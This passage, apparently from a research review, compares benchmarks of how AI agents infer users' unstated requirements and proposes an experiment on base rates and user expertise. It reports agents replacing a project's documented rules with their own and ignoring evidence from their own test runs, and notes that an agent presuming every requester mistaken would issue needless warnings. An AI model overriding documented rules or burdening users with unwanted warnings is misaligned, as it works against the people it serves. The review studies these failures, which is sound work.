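| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 65.5 | 39.3 | 68.0 |
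| Culture | 68.1 | 41.3 | 65.5 |
| Preferences | 42.1 | 29.4 | 78.4 |
| Education | 42.7 | 39.8 | 61.8 |

All these scores are from the inference-guided condition. Without any history, all six models inferred beliefs better in software and culture than in the other two domains. But five of the six, including this one, produced better solutions in education than in software.

The order changes again in the last column. After the model had read ten turns of the user's earlier interaction, its solutions for preferences went from scoring lowest to scoring highest, and preferences came first for five of the six models. Evidence about the individual apparently helps most where the usual case is least informative. The size of the improvement is probably specific to BASIS, though, because a language model wrote the histories and Ruan and colleagues checked that each one clearly showed the user's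 belief, which a real user's history often wouldn't.

### The payment that had already gone through

BASIS evaluates a proposed solution, whereas Liu and colleagues test whether an agent can finish a project for a user who knows only part of what the project requires. Their benchmark, TiGanEval, has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. Its main example is the payment retry mentioned earlier, where the timed-out payment has usually gone through already and the project requires the shop to charge each order exactly once.

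Each task has five requirements. The user's opening instruction covers at most two of them, and in 39% of the tasks it covers none. An agent can discover the rest from the project's files or by running experiments. If the work falls short, a simulated user describes the consequence, such as a double charge, and the agent can try again, for up to four attempts in total.

Liu and colleagues compared three set-ups:

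- Full: the instruction states all five requirements.
- Partial: the instruction is incomplete, and the prompt tells the agent to treat the user's messages as evidence, since the user may be wrong about causes.
- Literal: the instruction is equally incomplete, and the prompt forbids the agent to infer further requirements.

The table shows how often four of the models met all five requirements.

| Model | Full, first attempt | Partial, first attempt | Literal, first attempt | Partial, within four attempts |
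| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 3.1% | 29.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 59.4% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 10.9% | 62.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1% | 10.9% | 9.4% | 31.3% |

Across eight frontier models, the success rate on the first attempt was 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one, even though the partial prompt included a warning that the user might be wrong.

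Liu and colleagues also report the average share of requirements met, which was 16 to 34 points higher for the partial set-up than for the literal one on the first attempt. The comparison shows that inferring requirements helps, but not how much an ordinary agent would gain from the warning, because ordinary agents aren't told to take everything literally.

### Evidence that agents find and don't use

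Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts from the partial set-up and found that 72 involved mishandled evidence. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In 21, the agent's own test run showed the problem, but the agent changed nothing. In 10, the agent carried out the user's mistaken idea even though the records contradicted it.

One would expect the first kind of failure from an agent that puts general custom above the project's own practice. But Liu and colleagues don't report where the agents' rules came from, so some may simply have been errors.

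*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) describes a similar failure. In one of its tests, an agent listed a command called "solution" among the available programs and moved on without checking what it did. In another set of tasks, agents succeeded 76% of the time when the prompt contained the complete solution. They could use the information but didn't investigate it on their own initiative.

Models can do better when all the clues are in view. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) used a small grid of doors, keys and gems in *Theory of Mind in Action*. In one scenario, a person walks up to a red door and asks for the red key. A yellow door further on also blocks the way to the gem, so a helpful agent brings the yellow key too. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as 52 human participants in such scenarios, although the models had seen seven worked examples and the people only two.

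The log-file example is probably harder than that. In TiGanEval, models did worse on research tasks, partly because a missed software requirement usually shows up when the agent runs the program, while a missed research requirement has to be found by reading. A legal hold is like a research requirement in this respect, since the server will delete a held file without reporting an error.

### Why the studies report 47% and 56%

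The 47% from Ruan and colleagues and the 56% from Liu and colleagues measure different things. Ruan and colleagues had engineers judge whether the first instruction was sufficient and correct for the task, while Liu and colleagues had annotators judge whether it left out any important requirement that came up later in the session.

An instruction to reinstall an already installed package would count in the first study because it is wrong, even if it leaves nothing out. In the second study, a request to add a search box could count as incomplete if the user later asked for the results in date order, even though the original request was sensible.

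The 47% consists of 24% of instructions that were only incomplete, 14% that were only incorrect and 9% that were both. In total, 33% were incomplete, which is the figure most comparable to the other study's 56%. The 23-point difference is probably due at least partly to requirements that users thought of or decided to mention as the work went on.

### Phone requests with hidden requirements

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests to a simulated iPhone. One example, "Delete old documents to free up space", resembles the request to clear old logs. A reasonable user would want to keep active projects and files that have no backup, so the agent has to check for these before deleting anything.

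The scenarios fall into four categories: unstated goals (70), irreversible harm (56), privacy and security (46), and accessibility (33). To pass, a model has to meet every item on a checklist, and it can't ask the user anything.

| Model | All scenarios passed | Irreversible-harm scenarios passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | 50.0% |
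| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5% | 19.6% |

The best model failed more than half of the scenarios, though it met 72.7% of the individual requirements on average. Newer models have since replaced all those tested. The scores also don't measure how often agents fail in everyday use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed.

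The test bans questions, which makes it harsher than many real situations. If a real user made this request, an agent would be right to say "Some of these documents have no backup" and wait for an answer.

The test also doesn't separate requirements that users forgot from those they thought too obvious to state. Someone who asks an agent to forward an email thread to a supplier may have forgotten that it contains internal comments about pricing, or may have assumed that anyone would remove them. Either way, the agent passes if it removes the comments.

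### What older models filled in by default

In an earlier study, *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested which unstated requirements GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 meet without help. They collected 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products, and wrote prompts that each stated only some of them. They counted a model as having guessed an unstated requirement if at least 98% of its answers met it.

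| Type of unstated requirement | Cases in which the model guessed it |
| --- | --- |
| All | 41.1% |
| Format, such as opening with a summary | 70.7% |
| Conditional, such as warning about the weather | 22.9% |

A model that met a requirement in 90% of its answers would still count as not having guessed it, so these figures are not the shares of answers that met each requirement.

The pattern fits the idea that models rely on the common case. A summary at the start suits nearly every request, but a weather warning matters only for some trips. Yang and colleagues similarly suggest that format requirements are more universal, so developers have probably trained models to meet them, while conditional requirements concern unusual cases that are hard to predict.

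But a model could produce the same pattern without estimating what anyone had in mind. It may open with a summary by default. Conditional requirements are also harder to meet because the model must first detect that the condition applies, and it might fail to do that even if it had correctly estimated what the user wanted.

Another of their results counts somewhat against the idea that these guesses come from estimates about users. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce answers that were easy to skim, and users' expectations probably didn't change that much in three months.

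### What a good score would leave open

In BASIS and TiGanEval, the user has always misunderstood or missed something. An agent that assumed this about every requester would have an advantage on these tests, but in ordinary use it would keep warning people about things they had already allowed for. To measure whether agents can tell when a requester has missed a circumstance, a test would also need users who knew about it and left it out on purpose.

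These tests also don't show whether an agent's estimate comes from typical use. In the payment example, two agents could both meet the requirement by preventing double charges, one because it read the records and the other because programmers normally take that precaution when they write a retry.

They also don't show whether an agent adjusts correctly for an expert. A payments specialist might ask for the same retry knowing that the bank already blocks duplicate charges. Ruan and colleagues came closest to testing this, since they gave models information about the user's background. But they swapped in backgrounds from unrelated cases, so the fall in scores doesn't show how a model would treat the same request from an expert and from a novice.

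### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could answer both questions by keeping the request and the hidden circumstance the same while independently varying how often requesters have that circumstance in mind and what the agent knows about the requester's expertise. A brief search turned up no study that has done this.

The closest study is *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), in which models build block structures from two speakers' instructions. Each speaker gives 20 instructions, 12 of which leave out the number or colour of the blocks. For one speaker, the natural reading in context is always right, while for the other, the literal reading is often right. The experimenters measured whether models adapted by changing their confidence or asking more questions. They varied how reliably a model could fill in a speaker's omissions from context, but not the speaker's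 expertise or what most speakers have in mind.

The missing experiment could use an invented circumstance, as Bear and colleagues did with "flubbing", so that models can't rely on their training data. Suppose a company labels some of its log files "K7". An administrator asks an agent to clear the old logs, and the agent finds K7 files among them. The agent also has a record of 100 earlier requests that didn't mention the K7 files in the folder, and of how each requester replied when told about them.

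In one version of the record, 20 of the 100 had allowed for the files, and in the other, 80 had. In both versions, half of those who had allowed for them were records specialists, compared with 5% of those who hadn't. Technical jargon was equally common in the two groups. The correct estimates would then be:

| What the agent knows about the requester | Chance she allowed for the files, if 20 of 100 had | Chance she allowed for the files, if 80 of 100 had |
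| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 20% | 80% |
| She is a records specialist | 71% | 98% |
| She is not a records specialist | 12% | 68% |
| She writes in jargon | 20% | 80% |

For example, the first version includes 14 specialists, 10 of whom had allowed for the files, and 10/14 is about 71%.

An agent that ignores typical use would give the same answers in both columns, while an agent that applies the average to everybody would give the same answer in every row. If jargon alone raised an agent's estimate, the agent would be mistaking style for knowledge. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) also warns about copied jargon and reports that models are inconsistent in judging a user's expertise on a particular question, so the experimenters should check separately whether the agent recognised the specialist's expertise.

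They should record both what the agent does and the probability it states, since the BASIS results suggest that models don't always act on what they can infer. If we use the earlier figures for a reversible deletion and again assume that requesters who had allowed for the files want them deleted, the agent should ask whenever the chance that she allowed for them is below about 56%, which is true of three of the four cases in the first column and none in the second.

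The experimenters could also vary how many folders contain K7 files. Like the overall frequency of holds, this number shouldn't affect the agent's estimate once the agent has found some K7 files, as long as the record of replies stays the same.

Researchers can use an invented label to test whether an agent uses base rates correctly when it has them, but not whether its own sense of typical use is accurate. To test that, they would need real circumstances, such as legal holds and open log files. They could ask administrators who had just requested a clean-up which circumstances they had in mind, then compare the answers with the agent's estimates.
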